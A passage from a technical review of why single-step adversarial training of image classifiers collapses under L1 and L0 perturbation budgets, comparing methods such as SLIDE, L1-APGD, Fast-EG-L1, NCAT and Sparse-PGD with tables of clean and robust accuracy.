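Tramèr and Boneh also had this problem on CIFAR-10. They report, without giving figures, that a network overfits if SLIDE changes the same fraction of features at every step throughout training. They therefore drew the fraction at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20% of the features, or about 15 to 614. They also raised the number of steps from 10 to 20, because 10 steps gave too weak an attack. A wide ResNet trained this way for 205 epochs classified 90.8% of clean images correctly and 66.2% under three L1 attacks combined. It classified 84.7% correctly under the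 Pointwise Attack alone, so it did not have the weakness of Maini and colleagues' network. But the L1 budget was only about 7.8, and this easier threat model may have helped.

### A collapse with ten steps

Croce and Hein tracked the failure while training a CIFAR-10 classifier for 30 epochs at an L1 budget of 12. They trained it with ten-step SLIDE at its default setting, which changes 1% of the features, or 31, at each step. They measured its accuracy throughout under the same attack and under 100-step L1-APGD.

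At first the classifier resisted both L1-APGD and SLIDE. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. This happened on both training and test images. If each batch held the usual 128 images, the collapse came about ten epochs into training.

This looks like the collapse that FGSM causes in L-infinity training by always taking one full-size step. But SLIDE takes ten shorter steps and computes a new gradient before each, so its collapse must come from some other gap in the perturbations it generates for training.

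### Denser steps and an adaptive attack

The simplest remedy was to change more features per step. When Croce and Hein raised the share of features that SLIDE changes from 1% to 5%, or about 154 features, training no longer collapsed, but robust accuracy was only around 50%.

Training worked better when L1-APGD replaced SLIDE. The basic version of the attack, without the larger initial budgets, ran for ten steps and started with 5% of the features instead of the 20% used in testing. In such a short run, the attack adjusts the number of features at every step, so it can move from dense changes to sparse ones within a single perturbation.

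The network was again a PreAct ResNet-18, but with the softplus activation function, a smooth approximation of the more common ReLU. After 100 epochs it correctly classified 87.1% of clean images and 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack at a budget of 12, measured on 1,000 test images. With so few images, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way.

L1-AutoAttack relies heavily on L1-APGD, so a network trained on L1-APGD might have an unfair advantage. Croce and Hein therefore combined five attacks from outside the ensemble, including Brendel–Bethge and the Pointwise Attack. Accuracy under these five was 59.7%, a difference of six images from the L1-AutoAttack result, which they attribute to slight overfitting to the training attack. Under the Pointwise Attack alone, accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 8.4% for the network of Maini and colleagues, which had nearly the same architecture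 and the same budget.

Accuracy also fell gradually as the budget grew. It was 70.6% under L1-AutoAttack at a budget of 8, and 50.6% under a single run of L1-APGD at 16. For a rough comparison, Tramèr and Boneh measured 66.2% at 7.8. The newer network did better despite a slightly larger budget and stronger attacks, although it was less accurate on clean images.

The next best network in the 2021 comparison kept 51.9% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack at a budget of 12. Madaan and colleagues had trained it against several norms at once. It was a WideResNet-28-10, a much larger model, so network size does not explain the gain from L1-APGD.

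The table lists the L1-only training runs on CIFAR-10 for which the number of features per step is known.

| Training run | Steps | Features changed per step | Budget | Accuracy under the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 50 | 5 to 20, random | 12 | 7.9% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, SLIDE | 20 | 15 to 614, random | 7.8 | 66.2% |
| Croce and Hein, SLIDE at 1% | 10 | 31 | 12 | near 0% |
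| Croce and Hein, SLIDE at 5% | 10 | 154 | 12 | about 50% |
| Croce and Hein, L1-APGD | 10 | 154 at the start, then adaptive | 12 | 59.7% |

### Does a fixed number of features cause the collapse?

Croce and Hein suggest that SLIDE produces perturbations of similar sparsity, so training never covers large parts of the threat model. The network could then learn to handle these perturbations and stay vulnerable to the rest. L1-APGD would avoid this because it adjusts the sparsity for each image. They call this a hypothesis and leave a proper test to future work.

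Tramèr and Boneh's results support it, since their training failed with a fixed fraction and worked with a random one. But they also changed the number of steps, so the random fraction may not explain all of the improvement.

Other runs in the table are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Maini and colleagues varied the number of features at random and their network still failed, though perhaps their range of 5 to 20 features was too narrow to help. Training with SLIDE at 5%, which uses the same number of features at every step, did not collapse. Whether the number varies therefore does not by itself determine whether training collapses.

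The density of the steps may explain these runs better than their variety does. Both failed runs in the table used very sparse steps, of at most 31 features, while every successful run used much denser steps at least some of the time. This is weak evidence, because there are only five runs, from three groups, with different networks, schedules and budgets. Tramèr and Boneh also do not say which fixed fraction failed for them.

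SLIDE leaves out perturbations that make very large changes to a few features, so the network never trains on this part of the threat model. With the step size that Croce and Hein used in their tests, SLIDE at 1% moves each selected feature by about 0.1 per step. If the attack picked the same 31 features every time, the budget of 12 would limit each of them to a change of about 0.39. Ten steps are too few to turn twelve black features fully bright, even though the budget allows it.

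At 5%, however, each selected feature moves by only 0.02 per step, so no feature can change by more than 0.2 in ten steps. This attack is even less able to make a few very large changes, yet it did not cause a collapse. If training used the same step size as testing, the lack of such perturbations cannot have triggered the collapse. It could still partly explain why the final robustness was lower than with L1-APGD.

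### Projection, sparsity or strength?

L1-APGD differs from SLIDE in several ways, including its projection, its adaptive sparsity (how many features it changes per step) and its step size. Croce and Hein report no training runs that change only the projection or only the adaptive sparsity, so their results cannot show which difference made L1 training work.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is SLIDE at 1% versus 5%, but raising the percentage also changes how much of the budget the attack uses. SLIDE's shortcut projection leaves the most budget unused when steps are very sparse, so going from 31 features to 154 makes the perturbations denser and probably larger too. Either change could have prevented the collapse. Training on SLIDE at 1% with the exact projection would help separate the two. If that run also collapsed, unused budget would be an unlikely cause.

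Insufficient attack strength is the least convincing explanation for the collapse. Croce and Hein say that SLIDE at 5% gave poor final robustness because it is a weaker attack than SLIDE at 1%. If they are right, training was stable with the weaker attack and collapsed with the stronger one. Maini and colleagues used 50 steps, and their network still failed. The attack evidently has to stay strong against the network as it changes during training, which strength against other networks does not guarantee.

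It is also uncertain how much weaker SLIDE is at 5%. When Croce and Hein tested different settings on already trained networks, 3% beat the default of 1% on only three, all of which had been trained with L1 attacks. On a fourth network trained with L1 attacks, 1% was better by less than a point. These tests used 100 steps and did not include 5%, so they are only a rough guide to ten-step training, but they suggest that denser steps weaken the attack less on networks trained with L1 attacks.

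The gap of roughly ten points between SLIDE at 5% and L1-APGD still has no clear explanation. Initial density can't explain it, because both attacks start with about 154 features. The gap may come from L1-APGD's shift toward sparser steps, its projection, or its larger steps. The training setup could also account for part of it. The published curves for the SLIDE collapse cover 30 epochs, while the final L1-APGD network trained for 100, and Croce and Hein do not say how long the 5% run lasted or whether it used softplus.

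## Why does single-step L1 training collapse, and what prevents it?

Ten-step L1-APGD training is stable, but it takes eleven pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, while a single-step attack takes two. In *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022) looked for a way to get L1 robustness with a single-step attack. They began by adapting FGSM training from a random start, a standard single-step method for L-infinity, to an L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10. In their supplementary material, they report that the resulting ResNet-18 classified 89.9% of clean images correctly but 0.0% under L1 attacks. Stopping the training early raised robust accuracy to 32.5%, but clean accuracy was only 71.8% because the collapse came so early in training.

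### Sparse training, dense attacks

Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the coordinate step, which changes only the K features with the largest gradients. The training attack therefore rarely makes small changes to thousands of features, which an L1 budget also permits. They say the network may overfit to sparse perturbations and become vulnerable to relatively dense ones.

A network can resist sparse perturbations and still fail against dense ones. Suppose that, in a toy classifier, changing any feature lowers the correct class's score by the size of the change, up to a maximum of 0.02 per feature. An attacker who divides a budget of 12 equally among 31 features moves each by about 0.39 but lowers the score by only 31 × 0.02 = 0.62. Dividing the same budget among 600 features moves each by 0.02 and lowers the score by 12.

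The gradient at the clean image is the same for every feature here, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of 12 for both attacks, even though the sparse one will fail. If training included only perturbations of 31 features, a real network could lower its training loss by limiting each feature's effect in this way, but it would gain little protection against the rest of the L1 ball.

Croce and Hein's SLIDE experiments fit this account, since training collapsed when each step changed 31 features and stayed stable when each step changed about 154. Those runs took ten steps, so the attack could add new features as it proceeded, which is impossible with a single coordinate step. If that single step uses the whole budget from a fixed starting point, every training perturbation changes the same number of features by the same amount, except where the box constraint cuts a change short.

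### A Euclidean step with an L1 limit

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Fast-EG-L1, drops the coordinate step. (EG refers to Euclidean geometry.) The attack moves along the gradient w, rescaled to a fixed L2 length, and then projects the result into an L1 ball:

δ ← Π(δ + α · w/‖w‖₂), with α = √ε,

where Π is the projection into the L1 ball of radius 2ε, twice the test budget.

Fast-EG-L1 takes the steepest L2 step, which changes every feature in proportion to its gradient. It then projects the result onto the L1 ball, which shrinks each change by a common threshold λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero.

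The attack needs no fixed K, because the gradient determines how many features stay changed after the projection. Only a few do if their gradients are much larger than the others, and many do if the gradients are similar in size.

The step size √ε equals the L2 length of the longest perturbation that the test attack could use. The box constraint prevents any feature from changing by more than 1, so the square of each change is at most the size of the change. The sizes add up to at most ε under the test budget, so the squares do too, and the L2 length is at most √ε. When ε = 12, a perturbation that moves twelve features by a full unit has exactly this length.

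The four-pixel image from earlier, with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3) and gradient (1, −2, 2, 4), shows the difference between the two steps. The gradient has an L2 length of 5. With a test budget of 0.25, the step size and training budget are both 0.5. The Euclidean step is 0.5 × (0.2, −0.4, 0.4, 0.8) = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4). Its L1 size is 0.9, which exceeds the training budget by 0.4, so the projection shrinks each of the four changes by 0.1.

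| Attack step | Perturbation | L1 size | Pixels changed | Linear estimate of the rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate step, K = 1, budget 0.25 | (0, 0, 0, 0.25) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Coordinate step, K = 1, budget 0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Euclidean step before projection | (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Euclidean step after projection, budget 0.5 | (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 | 3 | 1.6 |

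At the same budget of 0.5, the coordinate step looks stronger on the linear estimate, at 2.0 against 1.6 for the Euclidean step. However, the Euclidean step changes three pixels instead of one, which is a sensible trade if the linear estimate is unreliable and the network needs to train on denser perturbations.

A rough estimate of the difference on CIFAR-10 assumes that the 3,072 gradient values follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and ignores the box constraint. A step of L2 length √12 then has an L1 size of about 153. Projecting it into the L1 ball of radius 24 leaves about 770 features changed, by an average of 0.03 each. SLIDE changes 31 features per step at its default setting. Real gradients may be more uneven than a normal distribution, which would leave fewer features changed after projection.

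### How large should the training budget be?

The radius of the L1 ball used in training matters a great deal. Jiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at five radii and tested them all at ε = 12.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 1.5ε | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 2ε | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 2.5ε | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 3ε | 70.05% | 48.10% |

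Robust accuracy varies by only about two points from 1.5ε upwards, so the exact choice is not critical. Jiang and colleagues use 2ε on every dataset. Clean accuracy falls steadily over the same range, as it usually does when training against larger perturbations.

The run at ε doesn't follow this pattern and has the lowest clean and robust accuracy. A larger perturbation cannot explain its low clean accuracy. The result resembles Sriramanan and colleagues' early-stopped network, which had 71.8% clean and 32.5% robust accuracy, so training at ε may have become unstable before the network had learned much.

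This run also weakens the case that the coordinate step alone causes the collapse. With a training budget of ε, Fast-EG-L1 is less than two points better than the 36.29% that Jiang and colleagues measured for FGSM with a random start. Doubling the training budget adds another twelve points. If the random-start run trained with the test budget, most of Fast-EG-L1's advantage comes from its larger training budget.

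The larger ball might still help by making the perturbations denser. A larger radius lowers the projection threshold, so more features stay changed. Under the same rough assumption about the gradient, about 430 features stay changed at radius 12 and about 770 at radius 24. But the perturbations also become larger in total, which could matter by itself. Training with coordinate steps at twice the test budget would help separate the two effects.

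### Remedies borrowed from L-infinity training

Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-L1 with six other fast methods, most of which came from work on L-infinity budgets. The simplest is FGSM-RS, the random-start method of Wong and colleagues.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) also use noise in N-FGSM, the method they introduce in *Make Some Noise*. They found that making the noise in the random start stronger and not clipping the final perturbation back to the budget prevented catastrophic overfitting at large L-infinity budgets. N-FGSM adds noise to the clean image, computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes the attack step from there. Without clipping, the perturbation can be larger than the test budget allows. In L1 training, the noise also spreads small changes over features that a coordinate step would leave unchanged.

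GradAlign, introduced in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, changes the training loss instead of the starting point. The paper attributes the failure of FGSM training to a loss that is strongly nonlinear near the training images. Even a network with a single convolutional layer can overfit catastrophically, and one filter can be enough to make the loss nonlinear. GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. If the gradient keeps the same direction throughout the allowed set, one step along it is a reliable attack. The penalty makes training slower because it depends on gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient computation.

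Adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples (ATTA) saves each image's perturbation at the end of an epoch and starts from it in the next. Each epoch still takes only one attack step per image, but the steps accumulate. This works only if the network changes slowly enough between epochs that an old perturbation remains useful. The adaptive step size method (AdaAT in the comparison) gives each image its own step size, with shorter steps for images with larger gradients, on the assumption that long steps on those images are the most likely to trigger the collapse.

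NuAT, or nuclear norm adversarial training, looks at a whole batch of images at once. Let f(X) be the matrix of the network's scores for a batch X, before it converts them to probabilities, with one row for each image and one column for each class. Let Δ hold the perturbations and Y the correct labels. The attack maximizes

L(f(X + Δ), Y) + λ‖f(X + Δ) − f(X)‖∗,

and training minimizes

L(f(X), Y) + λ‖f(X + Δ) − f(X)‖∗.

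Here λ is a weight the user sets, unrelated to the projection threshold. The network learns the labels from the clean images, and the second term penalizes changes in its scores under attack. Standard adversarial training instead applies the label loss to the attacked images.

The symbol ‖·‖∗ denotes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack on two images raises one class score per image by one unit. If it raises the first class's score for both images, the matrix of changes has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and its nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41. If it raises the first class's score for the first image and the second class's score for the second, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the norm is 2. Maximizing this norm therefore favours perturbations that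 affect the images in different ways, which gives the network more varied training examples.

The table shows robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack and the training time for each method.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step L1-APGD | 55.77% (2.58 h) | 42.18% (2.58 h) | not listed |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.27% (0.67 h) | 38.03% (0.67 h) | 46.74% (22.11 h) |
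| NuAT | 48.35% (1.01 h) | 36.46% (1.05 h) | 45.82% (29.18 h) |
| ATTA | 46.57% (0.67 h) | 33.74% (0.68 h) | not listed |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% (0.65 h) | 35.79% (0.66 h) | 30.28% (23.53 h) |
| GradAlign | 36.38% (1.52 h) | 33.19% (1.52 h) | not listed |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% (0.76 h) | 33.23% (0.71 h) | 36.64% (22.12 h) |
| AdaAT | 31.84% (0.88 h) | 28.64% (0.84 h) | 28.62% (26.96 h) |

Fast-EG-L1 is the best single-step method on all three datasets. On the two CIFAR datasets, it takes about a quarter of the time of ten-step training, but its robust accuracy is 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and about four points lower on CIFAR-100. NuAT is within two points of Fast-EG-L1 on all three datasets, but takes 50% longer to train on CIFAR-10 and about a third longer on ImageNet-100.

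GradAlign doubles the training time on CIFAR-10 and has practically no effect on robust accuracy. This would make sense if sparse perturbations are the cause of the collapse, because a penalty on the gradient's direction adds no dense examples to training. Alternatively, the penalty might need different settings for L1.

N-FGSM and ATTA do better on CIFAR-10, and both can make the training perturbations denser. N-FGSM does this by adding noise, and ATTA by accumulating steps that select different features in different epochs. But their results don't support the diagnosis consistently. On CIFAR-100, ATTA is only half a point better than FGSM-RS, and on ImageNet-100, N-FGSM is about six points worse.

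### Why the ten-step baseline is lower than in 2021

The 55.77% for ten-step training is 4.5 points below the 60.3% that Croce and Hein reported in 2021 for the same attack and budget. Sampling error explains at most part of this gap, since it is about three points either way for the 60.3%. Sriramanan and colleagues also list 59.5% for ten-step L1-APGD training with a ResNet-18, which is much closer to Croce and Hein's result.

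Differences in the training setup are the more likely cause. Croce and Hein replaced the usual ReLU activation with softplus, which could account for a few points. So could the length of training, the learning-rate schedule or how the checkpoint for testing was chosen. Absolute numbers from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which training method is better. The gap between a fast method and the ten-step baseline in the same paper is more informative.

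### A training budget that starts at zero

A year before Fast-EG-L1, Sriramanan and colleagues had already trained an L1-robust network with single-step attacks, which they describe as the first success of its kind. Their method is Nuclear Curriculum Adversarial Training, or NCAT. It combines the nuclear-norm losses of NuAT with a training budget that grows over time. They developed it mainly to train against several norms at once, but NCAT-L1, the version for L1 alone, works as follows for each batch:

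1. Shift every feature up or down at random by a small fixed amount.
2. Compute the gradient of the nuclear-norm attack objective at this noisy image.
3. From there, take the steepest L1 step inside the box, which Croce and Hein had derived a year earlier.
4. Update the network's weights with the nuclear-norm training loss.
5. Add the new weights to a running average, which serves as the final network.

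Step 3 requires sorting the features by gradient size, but Sriramanan and colleagues found that this took very little time compared with other work such as loading the data. They also set λ to zero in the attack on alternate batches, so that it maximizes only the label loss. This makes the perturbations more varied.

The L1 budget rises linearly from zero to 12 and stays there for the last ten epochs. The weight λ rises at the same pace to a final value of 5. Sriramanan and colleagues also tried schedules that respond to the network's current robust accuracy, but these had more settings to tune and were sensitive to the choice of norm.

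A gradual schedule suits single-step attacks because the linear estimate of the loss is most accurate for small perturbations. Early in training, when the budget is small, one step is enough to find a damaging perturbation. The network learns to keep its scores stable over that distance before the budget grows. It also trains on perturbations of many sizes, whereas training with a fixed budget includes few smaller ones. This could help prevent the fault that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in collapsed L-infinity networks, which resisted a full-size step but not a shorter one.

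Neither the schedule nor the nuclear norm prevented collapse on its own. When Sriramanan and colleagues added the schedule to FGSM with a random start, training still collapsed, but later. NuAT, which uses the nuclear norm, collapsed around epoch 50 of 100 when its budget was fixed. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at an L1 budget of 12. The first four are from Sriramanan and colleagues' ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter.

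| Training | Network | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | ResNet-18 | 1 | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start, stopped early | ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| NuAT | ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.8% | 1.2% |
| NuAT, stopped early | ResNet-18 | 1 | 81.2% | 36.1% |
| NCAT-L1 | ResNet-18 | 1 | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| L1-APGD | ResNet-18 | 10 | 85.9% | 59.5% |
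| NCAT-L1 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 80.7% | 56.1% |
| L1-APGD | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 83.7% | 61.6% |

With the smaller network, NCAT-L1 trails ten-step training by 3.6 points of robust accuracy and almost five points of clean accuracy. Moving to the larger WideResNet-28-10 adds 2.1 points for ten-step training but only 0.2 for NCAT-L1, although Sriramanan and colleagues trained the larger NCAT network for just 50 epochs.

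The result held over five runs with different random seeds. Robust accuracy stayed between 55.3% and 55.7%, and no run collapsed. NuAT and FGSM with a random start collapsed in almost every run.

Earlier L1 training had produced networks that resisted only the attack used in training, and NCAT-L1 could have the same fault. The network kept 65.2% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Its accuracy was lower under the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, as expected when gradients are informative. Accuracy also fell steadily to zero as the budget of a gradient attack increased. An attack that exploited the nuclear-norm objective itself was much weaker than AutoAttack, leaving NCAT with 75.3% accuracy. These results make gradient masking unlikely, though a stronger attack could still lower the robust accuracy.

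### Smoothness explains part of the stability

Sriramanan and colleagues looked for the reason in the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. High curvature makes a single-step attack unreliable because the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss a full step away. They hypothesised that the schedule and the nuclear norm each keep curvature low, and measured curvature on the CIFAR-10 test images throughout training.

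For FGSM with a random start, curvature rose by several orders of magnitude when the collapse began. The growing budget delayed this rise. But NuAT and NCAT had almost the same curvature until about epoch 50, when NuAT collapsed and NCAT did not. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore concluded that low curvature alone does not guarantee stable training. In these experiments, high curvature accompanied the collapse but was little use for predicting it.

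### NuAT's conflicting results

On the same dataset and with the same L1 budget, NuAT ends at 1.2% robust accuracy in Sriramanan and colleagues' experiments but reaches 48.35% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. For FGSM with a random start, the figures are 0.0% and 36.29%.

Jiang and colleagues may have tested the best version of each network saved before any collapse. This would explain the random-start results well, since Sriramanan and colleagues got 32.5% with early stopping. It would explain less of the NuAT result, since early stopping gave only 36.1% there. The remaining twelve points could come from a shorter schedule that ended before the collapse, a larger training budget or a different L1 step. NuAT's second place among the single-step methods in the earlier table is therefore weak evidence that it trains stably.

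NCAT and Fast-EG-L1 are also hard to compare. NCAT reaches 55.9% on CIFAR-10, against 50.27% for Fast-EG-L1, and its gap to the ten-step baseline is 3.6 points rather than 5.5. On the larger network, however, NCAT's gap is also 5.5 points. NCAT also averages the weights over training, which often improves robust accuracy whatever the attack. Its nuclear-norm loss takes as much computation as NuAT, which took 50% longer than Fast-EG-L1 on CIFAR-10.

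On ImageNet-100, NCAT-L1 reached 48.3% robust accuracy at an L1 budget of 255, with 64.9% clean accuracy. Fast-EG-L1 reached 46.74% robust accuracy at a budget of only 72. NCAT-L1's result looks much stronger, but differences in network, image size or training length could account for some of the gap, so these results don't establish which method is better.

### Are sparse steps enough to cause the collapse?

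Fast-EG-L1 and NCAT both prevent the collapse, but with very different training budgets. On CIFAR-10, Fast-EG-L1 uses a budget of 24 throughout training, while NCAT's budget never exceeds 12 and averages about 6.6 over a 100-epoch run. Stable single-step training therefore does not require a training budget above the test budget, although Fast-EG-L1 performs badly without one.

NCAT also makes it harder to blame the collapse on sparse steps. The steepest step inside the box changes about 25 features at a budget of 12, fewer than the 31 that SLIDE changes per step. If sparse steps alone could cause a collapse, NCAT should be among the methods most likely to collapse.

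However, its actual perturbations may be denser than this. The random noise changes every feature. Sriramanan and colleagues also multiplied the gradient by ten to balance it against the noise, then used Croce and Hein's projection to satisfy the budget and the box constraint. Projecting a scaled gradient can leave many features changed, much as Fast-EG-L1 does. Counting the features that remained changed in their training runs would show how far NCAT departs from the diagnosis.

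NuAT's collapse is harder to attribute to sparsity, because NCAT uses the same kind of nuclear-norm attack and differs mainly in its schedule. With that schedule, robust accuracy went from 1.2% to about 55.5%. Sparse steps probably make collapse more likely, but it also depends on how smooth the loss is and how quickly the training budget grows.

A later method for L-infinity and L2 budgets also adjusts the geometry of the attack step. In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari observe that at small budgets the collapse occurs mainly under L-infinity and much less under L2. Their attack chooses its norm according to how concentrated the gradient is in a few features, and it needs no added noise or smoothness penalty. Fast-EG-L1 moves toward L2 from L1, by replacing the very sparse L1 step with a denser one. An L2 step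 helps less under an L0 budget, because the projection removes all but a fixed number of the changed pixels, however dense the step was. Zhong and colleagues found the existing single-step remedies inadequate for L0 budgets.

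## Why does single-step L0 training collapse in a different way?

Sparse-PGD, the usual attack in L0 training, keeps a score for every pixel and changes the pixels with the highest scores. Each iteration uses gradients to update both the scores and the colours, and the attack draws a new set of pixels if it stops making progress. Training normally runs the attack for 20 iterations. With only one, the attack starts from random pixels and can update its choice only once.

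In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of their work, Zhong, Huang and Liu measured how much robustness is lost when the attack is cut to one step in two training methods. The simpler method, sAT, trains the network on images attacked with Sparse-PGD. sTRADES uses the label loss for clean images plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions. The table shows robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

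| Training method | 20 attack steps | 1 attack step |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| sTRADES | 61.7% | 31.0% |

Both sTRADES figures come from attacks that maximize the label loss. If the single-step attack instead maximizes the difference between the clean and attacked predictions, robust accuracy rises to 55.4%, so the choice of attack loss explains much of the drop. Single-step sAT also fails on other architectures, with robust accuracy of 0.8% on a small ConvNeXt and 0.1% on a small Swin Transformer.

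### Instability throughout training

Zhong and colleagues tracked single-step sAT over 100 epochs with training budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels. All three runs ended in catastrophic overfitting, even though each attack started from random noise. Clean accuracy swung widely throughout training, including the final phase, when the learning rate is low and accuracy usually stabilizes.

Single-step training collapses differently under an L-infinity budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat with more frequent checkpoints, the fall took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

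Some of this contrast may come from differences in measurement. Before measuring, Pan updated the averages that the network uses to normalize its internal signals, and Zhong and colleagues do not mention doing so. But Zhong and colleagues also report that the L0 runs never switched suddenly, within a few batches, to perfect accuracy under the training attack and zero accuracy under stronger attacks. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli made that suddenness part of their definition of catastrophic overfitting, so the L0 failure fits the term only loosely.

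The failure of random starts distinguishes L0 training less clearly. Zhong and colleagues describe random starts as effective for L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets. But in L-infinity training they often only delay the collapse, and Sriramanan and colleagues' L1 network ended at 0.0% robust accuracy despite a random start.

The L0 curves also show that, during training, the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. A likely explanation is that the attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network can learn to use.

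This too occurs outside L0 training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that single-step training can produce "abnormal" adversarial examples, which lower the loss instead of raising it. A few appear even before the collapse.

### Does scaling the perturbation reveal the weakness?

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that, after an L-infinity collapse, FGSM perturbations cut to 20% or 60% of their full length did more damage than the full ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) suggests that large training steps may lower the loss only near the edge of the allowed set, while the loss inside rises. If so, the training attack moves in a useful direction but by the wrong amount.

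Zhong and colleagues checked whether the same fault explains the L0 collapse. They generated a 20-pixel perturbation δ with one step of Sparse-PGD and measured accuracy on x + αδ for values of α between 0 and 1. Varying α changes how far the colours move but not which pixels are perturbed. All the networks in the table were trained with single-step sAT.

| Training budget | Clean (α = 0) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | sAA |
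|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 pixels | 70.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 pixels | 32.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

No scaling of the perturbation brings accuracy near zero, while sAA, also limited to 20 pixels, makes every network misclassify every image. The full perturbation even raises the accuracy of the network trained at 20 pixels by almost 13 points.

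This kind of scaling does find some successful adversarial examples, although the paper concludes that it finds none. At α = 0.2, accuracy is about six to eight points below clean accuracy on all three networks. In their slides for the paper, Zhong and colleagues make the more careful claim that scaling cannot find all the adversarial examples. The pattern resembles the L-infinity fault, since a small perturbation lowers accuracy more than a full one, but the drop is far too small to explain the result under sAA.

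The test also covers only a small part of what could be wrong with the magnitudes. A 20-pixel perturbation has 60 colour values that an attacker can choose separately, but multiplying them all by the same α never changes their relative sizes or turns an increase into a decrease. A more direct test, which the paper does not include, would keep the pixels from the single-step attack and let a strong attack choose their colours. If accuracy stayed high, the problem would be the locations.

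### The evidence for badly chosen pixels

Zhong and colleagues also compared the locations directly by counting the pixels at which a single-step perturbation differs from the one sAA finds, then dividing by the budget. A value of 2 means the two perturbations share no changed pixels. The measured values were between about 1.75 and 2. At a budget of 20 pixels, 1.75 means the perturbations share at most five changed pixels.

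From this result and the scaling test, they conclude that poor pixel locations are the main cause of the collapse. But the small overlap is hard to interpret without a comparison between two strong attacks. An image may have many damaging sets of 20 pixels, so two successful attacks could also choose almost entirely different ones. The comparison also used networks trained with 20-step sAT, so it does not show which pixels the single-step attack chose on the networks that failed.

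Later work better supports the location diagnosis. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested how well the gradient predicts the damage from changing one more pixel. On networks trained with sAT and sTRADES, pixels with larger predicted effects tended to do less damage. The gradient was also a poor guide to colour, though less so than to location. Choosing a new pixel's colour from the gradient's signs improved the attack 0.84 to 0.90 times as often as choosing an extreme colour at random.

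Sparse-PGD relies on this misleading gradient, and on these networks it failed on 75% to 84% of the images. Sparse-RS, which picks pixels at random and keeps a change only if it strengthens the attack, failed on 35% to 61%. These networks also came from multi-step training, so the result does not directly explain the single-step collapse, but it shows that an attack can choose bad pixels even after many steps.

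Bad locations are unlikely to be the whole cause. In normal 20-step sAT, the attack stops as soon as it fools the network. When Zhong and colleagues removed this rule, training at a budget of 40 pixels also collapsed, even though the attack had 20 steps to improve its locations. Replacing the usual labels with soft labels raised single-step sAT from 0.0% to 29.3% without changing how the attack selects pixels. Soft labels might still improve the locations indirectly, by producing a network with more informative gradients.

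They also tried adding random noise to extra pixels, partly to make up for the poor locations. On its own, this raised robust accuracy only to 0.3%. Random noise is a crude way to improve locations, so the result doesn't refute the diagnosis. Bad locations probably contribute to the collapse, but the experiments don't show that they are the main cause.

### Remedies from other norms

Zhong and colleagues tested eight existing remedies for catastrophic overfitting and tuned the settings of each. Most were developed for L-infinity and L2 budgets, and ATTA, GradAlign and NuAT also appeared in the earlier L1 comparison. The table gives their robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels.

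| Method | Main change to training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATTA | Starts from the image's previous perturbation | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | Penalizes changes in the gradient's direction near an image | 0.0% |
| FLC Pool | Removes high frequencies when the network reduces image resolution | 0.0% |
| N-LAP | Adds noise to images and perturbs the weights layer by layer | 0.0% |
| N-AAER | Adds noise and penalizes abnormal adversarial examples | 0.1% |
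| Free-AT | Uses each gradient computation to update both perturbation and weights | 8.9% |
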